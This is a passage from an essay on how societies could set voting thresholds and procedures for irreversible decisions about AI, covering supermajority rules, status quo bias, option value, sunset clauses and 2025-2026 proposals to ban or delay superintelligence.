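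A self-stable rule will survive, but it can still be unjust if the people it harms are too few to change it. The model does suggest that a society has a better chance of agreeing on how to classify AI decisions before a particular proposal has divided it. If everyone already knows how they would vote on the charter, and the same rule governs both votes, a vote on the rule cannot affect the result. B's 40 members cannot raise the threshold under simple majority rule before losing, and A's 60 cannot lower it under a two-thirds rule.

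### Who should do the sorting

A legislature can respond quickly to new technology, and voters can remove its members. But a majority that wants a proposal to pass can classify it as ordinary rather than constitutional. The Canadian arrangement adds a risk because members of parliament judge whether a majority is large enough after they know the result. A government that opposed independence could call 54 percent unclear, while one that needed separatist support to stay in office could accept 51 percent. The votes at the University of California show that a body that classifies by simple majority may also change its decision depending on who turns up.

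Judges can classify a proposal without deciding whether to adopt it, as the Supreme Court of Canada did when it held that secession required a constitutional amendment. They give public reasons, and they don't need to win the next election. But a government can appoint judges who share its views, and judges can expand their own influence by calling more questions constitutional. Their rulings can also come too late. A ruling that a company needed special approval to publish a model's weights is of little use after thousands of people have downloaded them. Irreversible AI decisions would be better reviewed in advance, as in France, where 60 members of either house of parliament can ask the Constitutional Council to review a bill before it becomes law.

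Members of a citizens' panel chosen by lottery have no party careers to protect, but the organisers can influence their answer through the wording of the question and the choice of experts. Random selection doesn't solve B's problem either. If a country divides 60 to 40, the larger group will have a majority on a randomly chosen panel of 100 about 97 percent of the time. When that majority votes as a bloc, the panel will reach the same result as the whole country. Letting a third of the panel refer a proposal to the special procedure would help B, because B would have enough members to do so about nine times in ten. But B could also refer proposals that don't deserve special treatment.

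A list fixed in advance is harder to manipulate once a dispute has begun. *Robert's Rules of Order*, the standard American manual for meetings, lists the motions that need a two-thirds vote, including those to end debate or take away someone's membership. A list of AI decisions could include giving a system control of the police or publishing the weights of models above a certain level of capability. But people can design proposals to avoid the list. A government that wanted to hand control to AI could buy systems for tax, welfare and policing under separate contracts, each too small to be covered. New systems may also create dangers that nobody thought to include.

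A reasonable compromise would be to adopt a list now and let a third of the legislature refer other proposals to a court. The court would have to answer within, say, 60 days, and the proposal could not take effect before then. B could use referrals to delay ordinary decisions but not block them. The list would also have to cover groups of related contracts, and removing an item from it should require at least as large a majority as approving a decision of that kind. In an emergency, the government could act at once if the measure expired within months and its effects were reversible.

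## Setting a supermajority threshold

A vote with a higher threshold is the most familiar special procedure for a proposal like the charter. The Catholic Church adopted a two-thirds rule for electing popes in 1179. Denmark's government needs the votes of five-sixths of parliament to transfer powers to an international body without a referendum. Thresholds like these often last out of habit. Someone choosing a threshold for AI decisions should be able to explain why it is above one half and why it is not higher.

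### The argument for one half

In Rae's count of 32 voting patterns among five people, each voter got her way most often under majority rule. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved Rae's general result that simple majority rule is the one decision rule that makes a voter least likely to back a proposal that fails or oppose one that passes.

If k people out of n support a proposal, adopting it disappoints n − k people and rejecting it disappoints k. Adopting proposals only when k is larger than n − k therefore disappoints the fewest people in every vote. If people vote independently and everyone is equally likely to support a proposal, the disappointments spread evenly over time, so the rule that is best for the group is also best for each member.

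With a persistent minority, only the first part of this reasoning holds. Suppose A and B take opposite sides in ten ordinary votes. Majority rule produces 400 disappointments, the fewest possible, but B's 40 members bear all of them, ten each. If B won four of the ten votes, the total would rise to 480, but the disappointments would be spread much more evenly, with six for each member of B and four for each member of A.

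Hyland also argues in *Majority rule* that the odds predict a person's record only over more than a thousand votes, and that few societies make that many major decisions. Hyland adds that an early vote can change the odds in later ones, as it would if a majority took away a group's right to vote.

The theorem also counts every disappointment equally, regardless of how much each person has at stake. A persistent minority's defeats probably harm it more than the count suggests.

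### Losses against the cost of agreement

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), Buchanan and Tullock gave simple majority no special status among voting thresholds. They identified two costs that a voting rule imposes on a typical citizen. The first is the loss she can expect when other people make decisions against her interests. It falls as the threshold rises and reaches zero at unanimity, because she can then block anything that harms her. The second is the time and bargaining needed to reach a decision. It rises with the threshold, and steeply near unanimity, because each of the last few voters can demand large concessions for agreeing. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the two costs.

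The calculation gives a reason to treat permanent decisions differently, because people keep bearing the losses but bargain only once. In these invented figures for a society of 100, a permanent decision causes three times the losses of an ordinary one but takes the same effort to agree on.

| Votes needed | Losses, ordinary decision | Cost of agreement | Total, ordinary | Total, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
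| 51 | 40 | 5 | 45 | 125 |
| 60 | 30 | 8 | 38 | 98 |
| 67 | 20 | 12 | 32 | 72 |
| 75 | 14 | 20 | 34 | 62 |
| 90 | 5 | 60 | 65 | 75 |
| 100 | 0 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

Of these thresholds, 67 is best for the ordinary decision and 75 is best for the permanent one. In practice, people would probably bargain harder over a permanent decision, which would lower its best threshold.

Nobody can measure these costs precisely. *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (2026) shows that Buchanan and Tullock's result also depends on an unstated assumption about the shape of the total cost curve. Without it, several thresholds could be equally good, or the best arrangement could be unanimity or leaving the choice to private individuals. Rae objected, more basically, that unanimity keeps a citizen's losses lowest only if an unwanted policy hurts her far more than the lack of a policy she needs.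 Doing nothing about AI can be harmful too.

### The break-even threshold

A designer who is willing to add up gains and losses can replace these curves with a simple formula. Let g be the gain to each supporter of a proposal, l the loss to each opponent, and s the share of voters in favour. The proposal does more good than harm if:

s × g > (1 − s) × l

Rearranging this gives the break-even share:

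s > l / (g + l)

In the charter example, g is 10 and l is 20, so the share in favour has to exceed 20/30, or two-thirds. With 66 supporters, the charter would bring society a net loss of 20, and with 67 it would bring a net gain of 10. A two-thirds rule therefore blocks the charter at 60 votes, which is the right result if the total is what matters. If g and l are equal, the break-even share is one half, which is the equal-stakes case in the Rae-Taylor theorem.

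Choosing a threshold therefore means guessing how much more opponents usually lose than supporters gain. The table shows the guess each threshold implies and how many people can block a proposal when all 100 vote.

| Votes needed | Loss per opponent ÷ gain per supporter | Smallest group that can block |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | About 1 | 50 |
| 60 | 1.5 | 41 |
| 67 | About 2 | 34 |
| 75 | 3 | 26 |
| 81 | About 4 | 20 |
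| 90 | 9 | 11 |

In principle, the threshold could vary with the stakes of each proposal. Messner and Polborn (2012), in *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, think this is usually unworkable because nobody could verify the stakes and people would fight over them. Hyland adds that strong feelings may come from bigotry or from not having considered the alternatives. A fixed threshold avoids these disputes but gives the wrong result in some cases. If each member of B lost only 5 from the charter, the net gain would be 400, but a two-thirds rule would still block it.

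### Small groups with large losses

A two-thirds threshold protects B because B has 40 members. Suppose instead that 80 people would gain 10 each from a different charter and 20 people would lose 60 each. The proposal passes easily, and society loses 400 overall:

80 × 10 − 20 × 60 = −400

The break-even share here is 60/70, or about 86 percent. A threshold of 81 votes would let these 20 people block the proposal, but it would also let any other 20 people block any proposal, including one they merely found annoying. Under a two-thirds rule, a group of 33 can lose everything it has and still be too small to block the proposal.

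*On the Optimal Majority Rule* models a committee that considers randomly generated proposals one at a time until enough members approve one. Requiring unanimity makes the committee wait too long, while too low a threshold leads it to accept poor proposals. The best threshold equals the probability that a given member gets more than the average benefit from a proposal. That probability is well above one half if most people usually do slightly better than average while a few suffer badly, so the model favours a higher threshold where such lopsided losses are common. However, a committee can't use a fixed threshold to identify the particular proposal that would ruin 20 people.

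A group large enough to block a proposal can still be outvoted. If ten members of B stay at home, A's 60 votes are exactly two-thirds of the 90 cast. Measuring the threshold against all eligible voters would prevent this, but every abstention would then count as a vote against. A could also buy votes by paying seven members of B 21 each. This would cost A 147 of its 600 gain, and the charter would pass by 67 to 33. The payments only transfer money from A to B, so the total would still be −200, and the 33 remaining opponents would still lose 20 each.

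### McGann's defence of majority rule

The political scientist Anthony McGann argues that simple majority rule protects the worst-off minority better than any supermajority rule. He imagines people choosing a voting rule without knowing their future interests or what arrangements will already be in place. A cautious person would compare the worst case under each rule, which is being stuck with an outcome she hates and cannot overturn by joining with others. A higher threshold means she needs more allies to overturn any outcome, so she could be stuck with more of them. The worst case can therefore stay the same or get worse, but it cannot improve.

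In one of McGann's examples, eight voters form three camps of three, three and two. Under majority rule, five votes win, so any two camps can form a majority and the camp of two is as useful an ally as either of the others. If the threshold rises to six, the two larger camps can decide everything and the smallest loses all its influence. At seven, no existing arrangement that lies between the three camps' positions can be changed.

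McGann believes that majority rule also encourages compromise. A group left out of the winning coalition can tempt one of the coalition's members with a better offer, so winners have reason to treat outsiders reasonably well. Under a supermajority rule, a minority that prefers the status quo can refuse to negotiate. In the United States Senate, for example, opponents of civil rights laws used the filibuster, which allows a minority of senators to keep a bill from reaching a vote.

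McGann's argument is strong for decisions that people can revisit, but it depends on being able to overturn bad outcomes later. Once the charter passes, nobody can overturn it, whatever threshold it had to meet. A low threshold would make it easier to impose the charter on the people it harms, without giving them any way to undo it. McGann judges a voting rule by the worst outcome a person could be stuck with, and by that test the charter should need more votes than an ordinary law.

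Breaking up the majority before the vote could still help. B needs only ten members of A to change sides, and McGann expects an outvoted group to win allies by offering its support on other questions. B would struggle to do this because the charter would leave few later votes in which it could return a favour. A minority that does not face a solid majority, such as the small party in the earlier test, would have a better chance.

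Part of McGann's argument applies even to permanent decisions. A minority that suffers under existing arrangements needs change, and a two-thirds rule lets 34 people out of 100 block it. A society could therefore require two-thirds to give an AI system permanent control of the police but only a simple majority to end a temporary arrangement. The higher threshold would protect people from losing their later votes, and majority rule would make it easier to change the arrangement with those votes.

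### Slower majorities

In *Counting the Many* (2014), the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg objects that supermajority rules give unequal weight to citizens' judgements. Under a two-thirds rule, one vote against offsets two in favour. She also doubts that these rules reliably help vulnerable people, since groups large and organised enough to block change are often already powerful.

The break-even formula partly addresses this. If opponents of a permanent decision typically lose twice as much as supporters gain, counting their votes double gives the right total. But everyone who votes no gets the extra weight, whatever their reason. If B proposed a permanent ban on AI systems that monitor its places of worship, the votes of A's members who opposed the ban would count double.

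Schwartzberg prefers what she calls complex majoritarianism, in which a simple majority still decides but the procedure makes people take time and deliberate. A proposal might have to pass more than once, with public debate in between. Sweden's parliament similarly amends the constitution by passing the same text twice, with a general election between the votes.

Repeated votes work well against temporary majorities. Suppose support for a proposal rises and falls at random, reaching a majority in one year out of five. If one vote is enough, its supporters can wait for a good year and win. If they must also win in each of the next two years, their chance of success after the first win is 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2). Repeated votes would be useful against the one-day majority of pop fans in Ingham and Kolodny's example.

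A delay would do little for group B, because a stable group A would pass the charter 60 to 40 at every vote. B would benefit only if some members of A changed their minds during the delay, perhaps after watching another country try something similar. The value of a delay therefore depends on how much people are likely to learn during it.

### Waiting and learning

Messner and Polborn study this question with a model of an irreversible project. In each of two periods, a voter would either gain 1 − c or lose c from the project, where c is a known number between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, each voter independently has an even chance of gaining in each period. Voters know their own first-period result but not their second. The group can adopt the project immediately, which commits it for both periods, or wait until voters learn their second-period results and vote again under the same rule.

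If the first vote is final and c is equally likely to take any value, simple majority rule is best on average. If the group can wait, the best threshold is between about 64 percent (7/11) and two-thirds, and simple majority is the worst of all thresholds from one half to unanimity.

Suppose there are 101 voters and c is 0.8, so each winner gains 0.2 and each loser loses 0.8. Everyone would reject this project in a single final vote. Even a voter who gains 0.2 in the first period expects to lose 0.3 in the second, leaving her 0.1 worse off overall.

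If the group can instead wait and vote again by simple majority, the same voter knows that the project has about an even chance of passing next time, when she may be one of the losers. She loses about 0.13 on average if the group waits, so she votes to adopt the project now and lose only 0.1. All the first-period winners reason the same way. The project has a 50 percent chance of passing at once and, if it fails, a 50 percent chance of passing later, so a project that everyone would have rejected in a final vote has a 75 percent chance of going ahead.

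A two-thirds rule prevents this. The project would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the 68 votes it would need in the second period. First-period winners can safely wait, so everybody votes no. A higher threshold has the opposite effect on very good projects, because voters who would lose in the first period become more willing to accept the project now if they worry that it will fail later.

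Messner and Polborn also find that being able to wait can make a society worse off. With more than five voters, a single final vote by simple majority gives a better average result than a process that allows waiting, even with the best threshold. This doesn't contradict Schwartzberg, because supporters in Messner and Polborn's model need to win only one of the two votes, whereas under her approach they would have to win every time. But it is a reason not to rely on another vote after a rejection.

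If the group has at most a 50 percent chance of being able to end the project, and ending it requires the same threshold as starting it, the best threshold is still between about 64 and 75 percent. A small chance of reversing an AI decision would therefore not justify returning to simple majority rule.

The model fits decisions whose effects on particular people are still unclear, as is probably the case with many proposals about AI. Messner and Polborn say it fits badly where voters already know their future preferences, as with job quotas for a particular group. As people's later interests become easier to predict from their present ones, the best threshold in the model moves back towards one half. Members of A and B already know how they feel about the charter, so B cannot rely on this argument, and its case for a two-thirds rule depends on its larger losses.

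### Repeated attempts

Moldovanu and Rosar (2021), in *Brexit*, consider a society that can vote repeatedly on whether to leave but cannot reverse a decision to leave. The number of people who would gain from leaving in the short term changes at random from one period to the next. If voters expect leaving to win soon anyway, they see little benefit in remaining for now, so those who would gain today vote to leave. This can happen even when everyone would be better off if the society never left. A high enough supermajority threshold makes an early exit unlikely and removes this reason for voting to leave.

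Setting the threshold too low can also do far more harm than setting it too high. Where leaving is never the best choice, the loss from using simple majority can grow without limit as people give more weight to the future. Where leaving is likely to be better, the loss from an excessive threshold stays limited, because even people who would lose today start voting to leave when they expect a long and harmful delay. So if a designer is unsure about the right threshold for an irreversible AI decision, one that is somewhat too high is safer. The model assumes that remaining keeps the options open, which may not be true if other countries or companies are changing the situation in the meantime.

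A high threshold becomes less protective if supporters can keep trying, because they need to win only once. Suppose the charter has a 5 percent chance of reaching 67 votes in any given year. Over 20 annual votes, the chance that it passes at least once is about 64 percent.

Moldovanu and Rosar suggest making rejection final too if the margin is large enough. With 100 voters, 67 or more votes in favour would adopt the charter, 33 or fewer would reject it for good, and anything in between would lead to another vote. They find that this avoids the worst results of simple majority rule without requiring a precisely chosen threshold, if people care enough about the future. But a permanent rejection also binds later voters, and a society may be unable to guarantee it. If A and B kept voting 60 to 40, the question would come back every year.

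Another option is to combine a high threshold with Schwartzberg's repeated votes. If the charter needed 67 votes in two consecutive years, its chance of passing within the 20 years would fall from 64 percent to less than 5 percent, assuming each year's result was independent of the last. If support tended to persist from year to year, the second vote would give less protection. It would also delay good proposals by at least a year.

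## When doing nothing about AI is also a decision

Status quo bias is the advantage a decision rule gives to the default, which is what happens if no proposal passes. The bias grows as the threshold for passing a proposal rises. If a proposal needs 67 votes out of 100, any 34 voters can preserve the default. In the charter example the bias did no harm, because refusing the charter left everybody as they were.

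People disagree about what the default is for AI and how much harm that default does. Without a law, companies go on building more capable systems, while under a ban, society loses whatever benefits those systems would have brought. If changing the law takes a two-thirds vote, a 60 percent majority can neither ban development where it is legal nor lift a ban already in place.

Blocking a ban on AI and keeping one in place can both have permanent effects. A company could publish a dangerous model while a minority blocks the ban, and nobody could recall the copies. A ban could also last so long that people die of diseases that AI would have helped to cure.

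### Two kinds of status quo

In *The Reversal Test*, the philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006) point out that "status quo" can mean the present state of something or the state that results if nobody intervenes. The two are very different for AI. A pause would keep AI systems roughly as capable as they are today, but only by stopping companies from doing what they would otherwise do, so both supporters and opponents of a pause can claim to be defending the status quo. Meta's Alexandr Wang used the second sense in November 2026 when, according to Common Dreams, he warned that the industry needed to depart from the "default path".

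The default can also be very unpopular. Thezvi's blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports a poll in which 64 percent of people supported prohibiting superintelligence until certain conditions are met, and 5 percent supported the status quo. The organisers of a campaign for the prohibition cited this poll, which is a reason for some caution about the figures. But even if they are exactly right, the status quo continues until somebody passes a law.

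A designer can at least make the default explicit by having the ballot paper state what is expected to happen if the proposal fails, who expects this and how long it would last. An independent office could publish the estimate before the campaign begins. Voters would still disagree about the estimate, but they would be comparing two futures instead of comparing a risky proposal with an imaginary world in which nothing changes.

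### When refusing the charter has a cost

Suppose a neighbouring country adopts an AI system like the one in the charter and takes business from the industries in which A's members work. Without the charter, each A member would now lose 15. With it, each would still be 10 better off than today, so each gains 25 by adopting it instead of refusing it. B's members work in other industries and would still lose 20 each under the charter.

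With the formula for the break-even share, the charter now does more good than harm if more than 20/45 of voters support it, or about 44 percent. It has 60 percent. The total is:

60 × 25 − 40 × 20 = +700

A two-thirds rule, which gave the right result before, now blocks a change worth 700. The table shows how strongly the answer depends on the default. In every row, the charter leaves each A member 10 better off than today and each B member 20 worse off.

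| What happens without the charter, compared with today | Gain to each A member from adopting it | Loss to each B member | Break-even share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 10 | 20 | 67 percent | −200 |
| Each A member loses 15 | 25 | 20 | 44 percent | +700 |
| Everyone loses 15 | 25 | 5 | 17 percent | +1,300 |
| Everyone gains 5, perhaps from a safer system | 5 | 25 | 83 percent | −700 |

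This gives A a reason to exaggerate how bad things will be without the charter. A could also make them worse. If budgets need only a simple majority, A's 60 members could cut funding for public institutions until refusing the charter would be worse for B's members than accepting it. A designer who sets a high threshold for permanent decisions should therefore also protect the default, for example by guaranteeing existing funding until after the vote.

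B would also still have its other complaint with a total of +700, because it would lose a vote that nobody could reopen, as part of a long series of defeats.

### The reversal test

People can also favour the status quo when no voting rule favours it. Bostrom and Ord use "status quo bias" for the mistake of thinking an option better because it preserves the status quo. One of their examples is a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Each group chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60.2 percent chose to keep what they had, and 5.7 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3 percent chose to keep what they had, and 5.8 percent chose the other group's more reliable service.

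Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is a way to detect this bias by asking people who think increasing something would be bad whether decreasing it would be good. If they think both changes would be bad, they need to explain why the present amount is best. They may have a good explanation, such as the disruption of changing or the risk of a very bad result.

The pace of AI development suits this test. Someone who opposes slowing it down should say whether speeding it up would be better, and vice versa. A person who rejects both changes is claiming that the companies have found the right speed without trying to.

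Bostrom and Ord offer a second version, the double reversal test, for people who oppose a change because of the burden of making it. Applied to AI, it might go like this. A fire destroys several chip factories and threatens to halve the pace of development, so the government pays for new factories to keep the pace as it was. Years later, the old factories reopen, and the pace will rise sharply unless the government closes the new ones. Someone who would leave them open has a reason to support a faster pace today, while someone who would close them can consistently say that the present pace is about right.

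The test is less useful for a handover. Bostrom and Ord say that it gives a less definite verdict on very large changes. B could also pass it easily. If B opposes both giving an AI system permanent control of public institutions and permanently banning AI from them, its reason can be that it wants to be able to vote on the question again, which does not depend on a preference for the status quo.

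### What waiting is worth

B's reason has a precise economic version. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that when a decision is irreversible and its effects are uncertain, keeping the choice open has value in itself, now usually called option value or quasi-option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest case, in which a society chooses in each of two periods whether to preserve or develop a piece of land. Developing the land in the first period can't be undone. If the society waits, it learns the true value of development before it chooses again.

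Suppose a permanent act, such as adopting a charter, brings +100 with probability 0.6 and −120 with probability 0.4. Not acting is worth 0. Acting now is worth:

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = +12

Since 12 is more than 0, someone who had to decide today should act. But suppose that waiting one period costs 10 and reveals the truth. The society would then act only if the result would be good, so waiting is worth:

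0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 − 10 = +50

Without the cost, waiting would be worth 60, which is 48 more than acting now. This difference is the option value, and it equals the expected loss the society avoids by waiting (0.4 × 120). Acting now is better once the cost of waiting exceeds 48. Fisher shows that option value can never be negative, because a person can change her plan if she learns something useful and keep it if she doesn't.

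Waiting helps only if people learn something, though, so its value can be zero. The table assumes that a study during the waiting period correctly predicts the result a given percentage of the time, whether the result is good or bad.

| How often the study is right | Value of waiting at a cost of 10 | Highest cost at which waiting pays |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 50 | 48 |
| 80 percent | 28.4 | 26.4 |
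| 60 percent | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| No study | 2 | 0 |

Acting now is worth 12, so the society should not wait in the cases shown in the last two rows. A pause in AI development that produced only weak evidence could therefore leave the society worse off than acting now.

The value of waiting also depends on where the evidence comes from. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives over time whether or not anyone develops the land. This is plausible for a valley, because people can study its value to visitors without building a dam. It is less plausible for AI, because some evidence about what a more capable system will do may come only from building one. Small, reversible trials can sometimes provide that evidence. When they can't, people who want to wait have to explain what they expect to learn by waiting.

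Waiting also keeps the choice open only if nobody else makes it in the meantime. Suppose another country or company might take the same permanent step during the wait, with the same odds of success. In the example, waiting is better than acting now unless the chance of this is above 79 percent. If the rival would be careless enough to make the expected result −60, acting now is better when the chance is above about 32 percent.

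In the Forethought essay *How to Make the Future Better*, William MacAskill is cautiously hopeful about such rivalry. A country that secretly broke an agreement to slow down could gain a great deal, but spying would make the secret hard to keep. He also thinks the leaders of the United States and China would probably dislike extremely rapid change because it could threaten their own positions.

### Why a majority might refuse a free trial

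Arrow and Fisher treat society as one decision-maker. The economist Strulovici (2009) showed in *Learning While Voting* that a divided society may refuse to learn even when learning requires no sacrifice. In his model, a group repeatedly chooses between a safe option, which gives everyone the same payoff, and a reform that is good for some people and bad for others. People find out whether the reform is good or bad for them only while it is running, and a majority can end it at any time.

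Voters in this position have two fears. One is that they will turn out to be losers after the winners have become a majority and can keep the reform forever, which Strulovici calls the "loser trap". The other, "winner frustration", is that they will turn out to be winners but the remaining voters will end the reform. These risks make majorities experiment less than would be best for the group.

An invented example shows the loser trap. A town of 100 people could try out an AI system that assigns public housing. There is a 30 percent chance that 90 people would gain 2 each and 10 would lose 5 each, and a 70 percent chance that 60 would gain 2 each and 40 would lose 5 each. No resident knows which case is true or whether she would gain or lose. A short, free trial would reveal both.

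| Result of the trial | Chance | Total if the town keeps the system | Votes to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 gain, 10 lose | 30 percent | +130 | 90 |
| 60 gain, 40 lose | 70 percent | −80 | 60 |

Under simple majority rule, the town would keep the system in both cases. The expected total would be 0.3 × 130 − 0.7 × 80, or −17, so everybody would vote against the trial. But if keeping the system required 72 votes, the town would keep it only in the good case. The expected total would then be 0.3 × 130, or +39, and everybody would vote for the trial. So a higher threshold for making a measure permanent can make people more willing to try it.

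No single voting threshold is best for all cases in Strulovici's model. Requiring a unanimous vote to keep the reform removes the loser trap but maximizes winner frustration. He finds that a threshold that rises over time, on a schedule fixed at the start, can produce the best result. If the reform is worthwhile, the number of people who know they have gained should grow during the trial, so the number of votes required to keep it can grow too.

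This result supports trials of AI systems only if people can stop them, which they could not do with the charter or a published model. It also requires that voters don't know in advance who will lose, but B's members do. Strulovici's model also leads to a different conclusion if the news that arrives is bad. Suppose a system works smoothly for most people but occasionally ruins someone, perhaps by wrongly accusing her of fraud. People who have not yet been harmed grow more confident over time, and they may outvote the victims and continue for too long. That version describes AI at least as well as the first.

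The laboratory evidence is also mixed. In *Collective experimentation* (Freer, Martinelli and Wang, 2020), groups played a simplified version of the game under either majority rule or the theoretically best rule, which allows no vote in the middle of the trial. The groups using majority rule did better. So a designer should be wary of using a complicated schedule of thresholds just because it is optimal for perfectly rational voters.

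### Temporary measures that expire

Sunset clauses, which make a measure expire unless people renew it, are a simpler way to gain experience without settling a question. Forethought recommends them for any major new law or institution, particularly where nobody yet knows enough to decide well. MacAskill's examples include what rights AI systems should have and who may use resources in space. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who thought every constitution and law should expire after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living.

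MacAskill's best precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements. They started negotiating permanent agreements after five years, and these took effect four years later. He says the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Groups like B might also accept an AI system more readily if its mandate had an end date.

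If AI speeds up change, years may be the wrong unit for setting when a law expires. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after AI systems have done a certain amount of computation. He also describes restrictions triggered by events, such as limits on claiming space resources that apply once the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's.

An expiry date doesn't remove status quo bias, because some default still takes effect when the date arrives. If permission to use an AI system expires, people go back to doing the work themselves, if enough of them still can. If a ban on building superintelligence expires, companies can build it without another vote. A sunset clause on a ban can therefore lead to an irreversible act that no majority chose.

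Strulovici finds that committing to a reform for a fixed period, however it turns out, does not always give the best result. Letting voters choose the length of the next period and the threshold for the next renewal as they go along does not always help either, because the side in control can choose terms that ignore the other side. The original law should therefore set the number of votes needed for each renewal.

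### Equal thresholds

A designer could also require the same supermajority for permanent action and permanent prohibition, and let a simple majority decide everything temporary. With 100 voters and a two-thirds threshold, an irreversible handover would need 67 votes, and so would a ban that nobody could lift, such as one set by a treaty that did not allow withdrawal. A five-year permit or a five-year ban would need only 51.

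With the costly default, A's 60 votes would not be enough to pass the charter but would be enough to adopt a five-year version of it. A would get some of the benefit, the society would learn how the system worked, and members of A who changed their minds could vote against renewal. B would lose the first vote and probably the second, but it could block a renewal by winning over only 11 members of A, instead of having no further chance.

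This arrangement largely removes the default's advantage in the short term, because a majority can always choose between a temporary permit and a temporary ban. But temporary measures can have permanent effects. A five-year permit to publish model weights is permanent for every model published under it, so it would need 67 votes. Five-year bans could also last for a century if 51 people voted to renew them each time. The losing side could at least reopen the question every five years, but some of them would not live long enough to benefit.

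### A ban until the public agrees

In October 2025, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed the statement. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists signatories as far apart as Hinton, a pioneer of AI research, and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

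The statement would reverse the default by requiring people who want to build superintelligence to meet both conditions, whereas now people who want to stop it have to get a law passed. It does not specify how many people must agree to impose the ban, but the word "strong" suggests that lifting it would take more than a bare majority. If "strong" means two-thirds and the same threshold applied to imposing the ban, the 64 percent in the poll would fall just short.

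The signatories can defend this difference. Parliament could lift a ban, but perhaps nobody could undo the creation of superintelligence, so the ban corresponds to waiting in the option-value example. The argument works only if people learn something during the ban. The first condition, a scientific consensus about safety, seems to assume that they will. But if scientists can establish safety only by studying systems close to superintelligence, a ban that covered such research would prevent the work that could end it.

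No one is designated to judge whether either condition has been met. Somebody would have to decide who counts as a scientist, how many dissenters a consensus can include, and whether public buy-in is measured by a poll, a referendum or a vote in parliament. If consensus required four-fifths of experts, slightly more than a fifth could keep the ban in place indefinitely. Strong buy-in from the public as a whole could still leave out a group like B, or a smaller group with even more to lose.

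In its own announcement, the institute describes the second condition, public buy-in, as "sorely" lacking (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*).

### The proposals of 2026

The main American proposals of 2026 differ in how a pause or slowdown would end. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, the bill would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until the government had established federal safety rules, and create a new agency to oversee the technology. The pause would therefore have no set end date.

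In July, the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wants the world's major powers to agree to a "verified slowdown", with companies in several countries developing AI slowly and openly instead of racing in secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the proposal, says companies should disclose everything except their models' weights so that outsiders can check their work.

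If a pause ends only when a certain event happens, whoever can delay the event can prolong the pause. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill, for example, would continue if Congress could not agree on safety rules, even if most members wanted it to end. If a pause instead ends on a fixed date, people who oppose safety rules could block them until that date and then build without any. A bill could set an end date but let a simple majority extend the pause one year at a time if the rules are not ready, so that neither side could win just by causing delay.

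The AI Futures plan is clearly better for learning, because it would let companies keep building slowly and in view of outsiders, which could produce evidence that a complete halt might not. But it relies on an international agreement and on companies complying with it. Common Dreams reports that in November Will Fithian, the statistician who criticised Wang's warning, proposed that the companies stop training new frontier models at once and that the government then negotiate with China to make the halt international. This would reduce the risk of an irreversible mistake during the negotiations, but would give a rival more time to take the lead if they failed.

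### The people who cannot wait

Critics of delaying AI argue that people will die because of the delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and that superintelligence might prevent many of these deaths. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who might die during an operation but will certainly die of the disease without it.

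His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence could keep everybody's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would live about 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that superintelligence kills everyone immediately. Building it now raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

A person who wants only to live as long as possible should accept a risk of death of up to about 97 percent. If the gain were just 20 years, from 40 remaining years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be about 33 percent.

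Bostrom then considers waiting while safety research reduces the risk. In most of his cases, the best delay is no more than a few years. The delay is short if research progresses very quickly, because the danger soon passes, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. He favours moving quickly to the point where developers could build such a system, then pausing briefly before they fully deploy it. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

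In the option-value example, Bostrom's claim would be that the loss from waiting is far greater than 10. He is right that a designer has to count this loss. At the present rate, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay, but what matters is how many of those deaths superintelligence would have prevented, which nobody knows. The critic who wrote in Persuasion against a treaty ban makes a similar point about threats to humanity, that a ban aimed at AI-designed viruses might also prevent AI-designed vaccines.

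The conclusion depends heavily on the figure of 1,400 years and on what Bostrom leaves out. He counts only people who are alive now, so the loss from extinction includes their remaining years but not the lives of later generations. A majority that voted to build superintelligence would also be choosing it for everyone, unlike a patient who chooses an operation for himself. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, finds Bostrom's support for moving fast "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

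The dispute also divides people by age. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to anyone's life. Someone who expects to live five more years would gain from building it now if the risk of extinction were below 80 percent. For someone with 60 years left, the limit is 25 percent. At risks between those two figures, the old and the young would want opposite things. A ten-year pause would be permanent for many of the old, who would die before the next vote.

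A pause could be fairer to the oldest voters without being shorter. The statement on superintelligence acknowledges that AI tools may improve health, so a law could ban superintelligence while exempting medical systems that people can switch off. Lawmakers could also hold renewal votes every year or two instead of every ten years, so more of the oldest voters would live to vote in the next one.

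## Giving minority groups a veto

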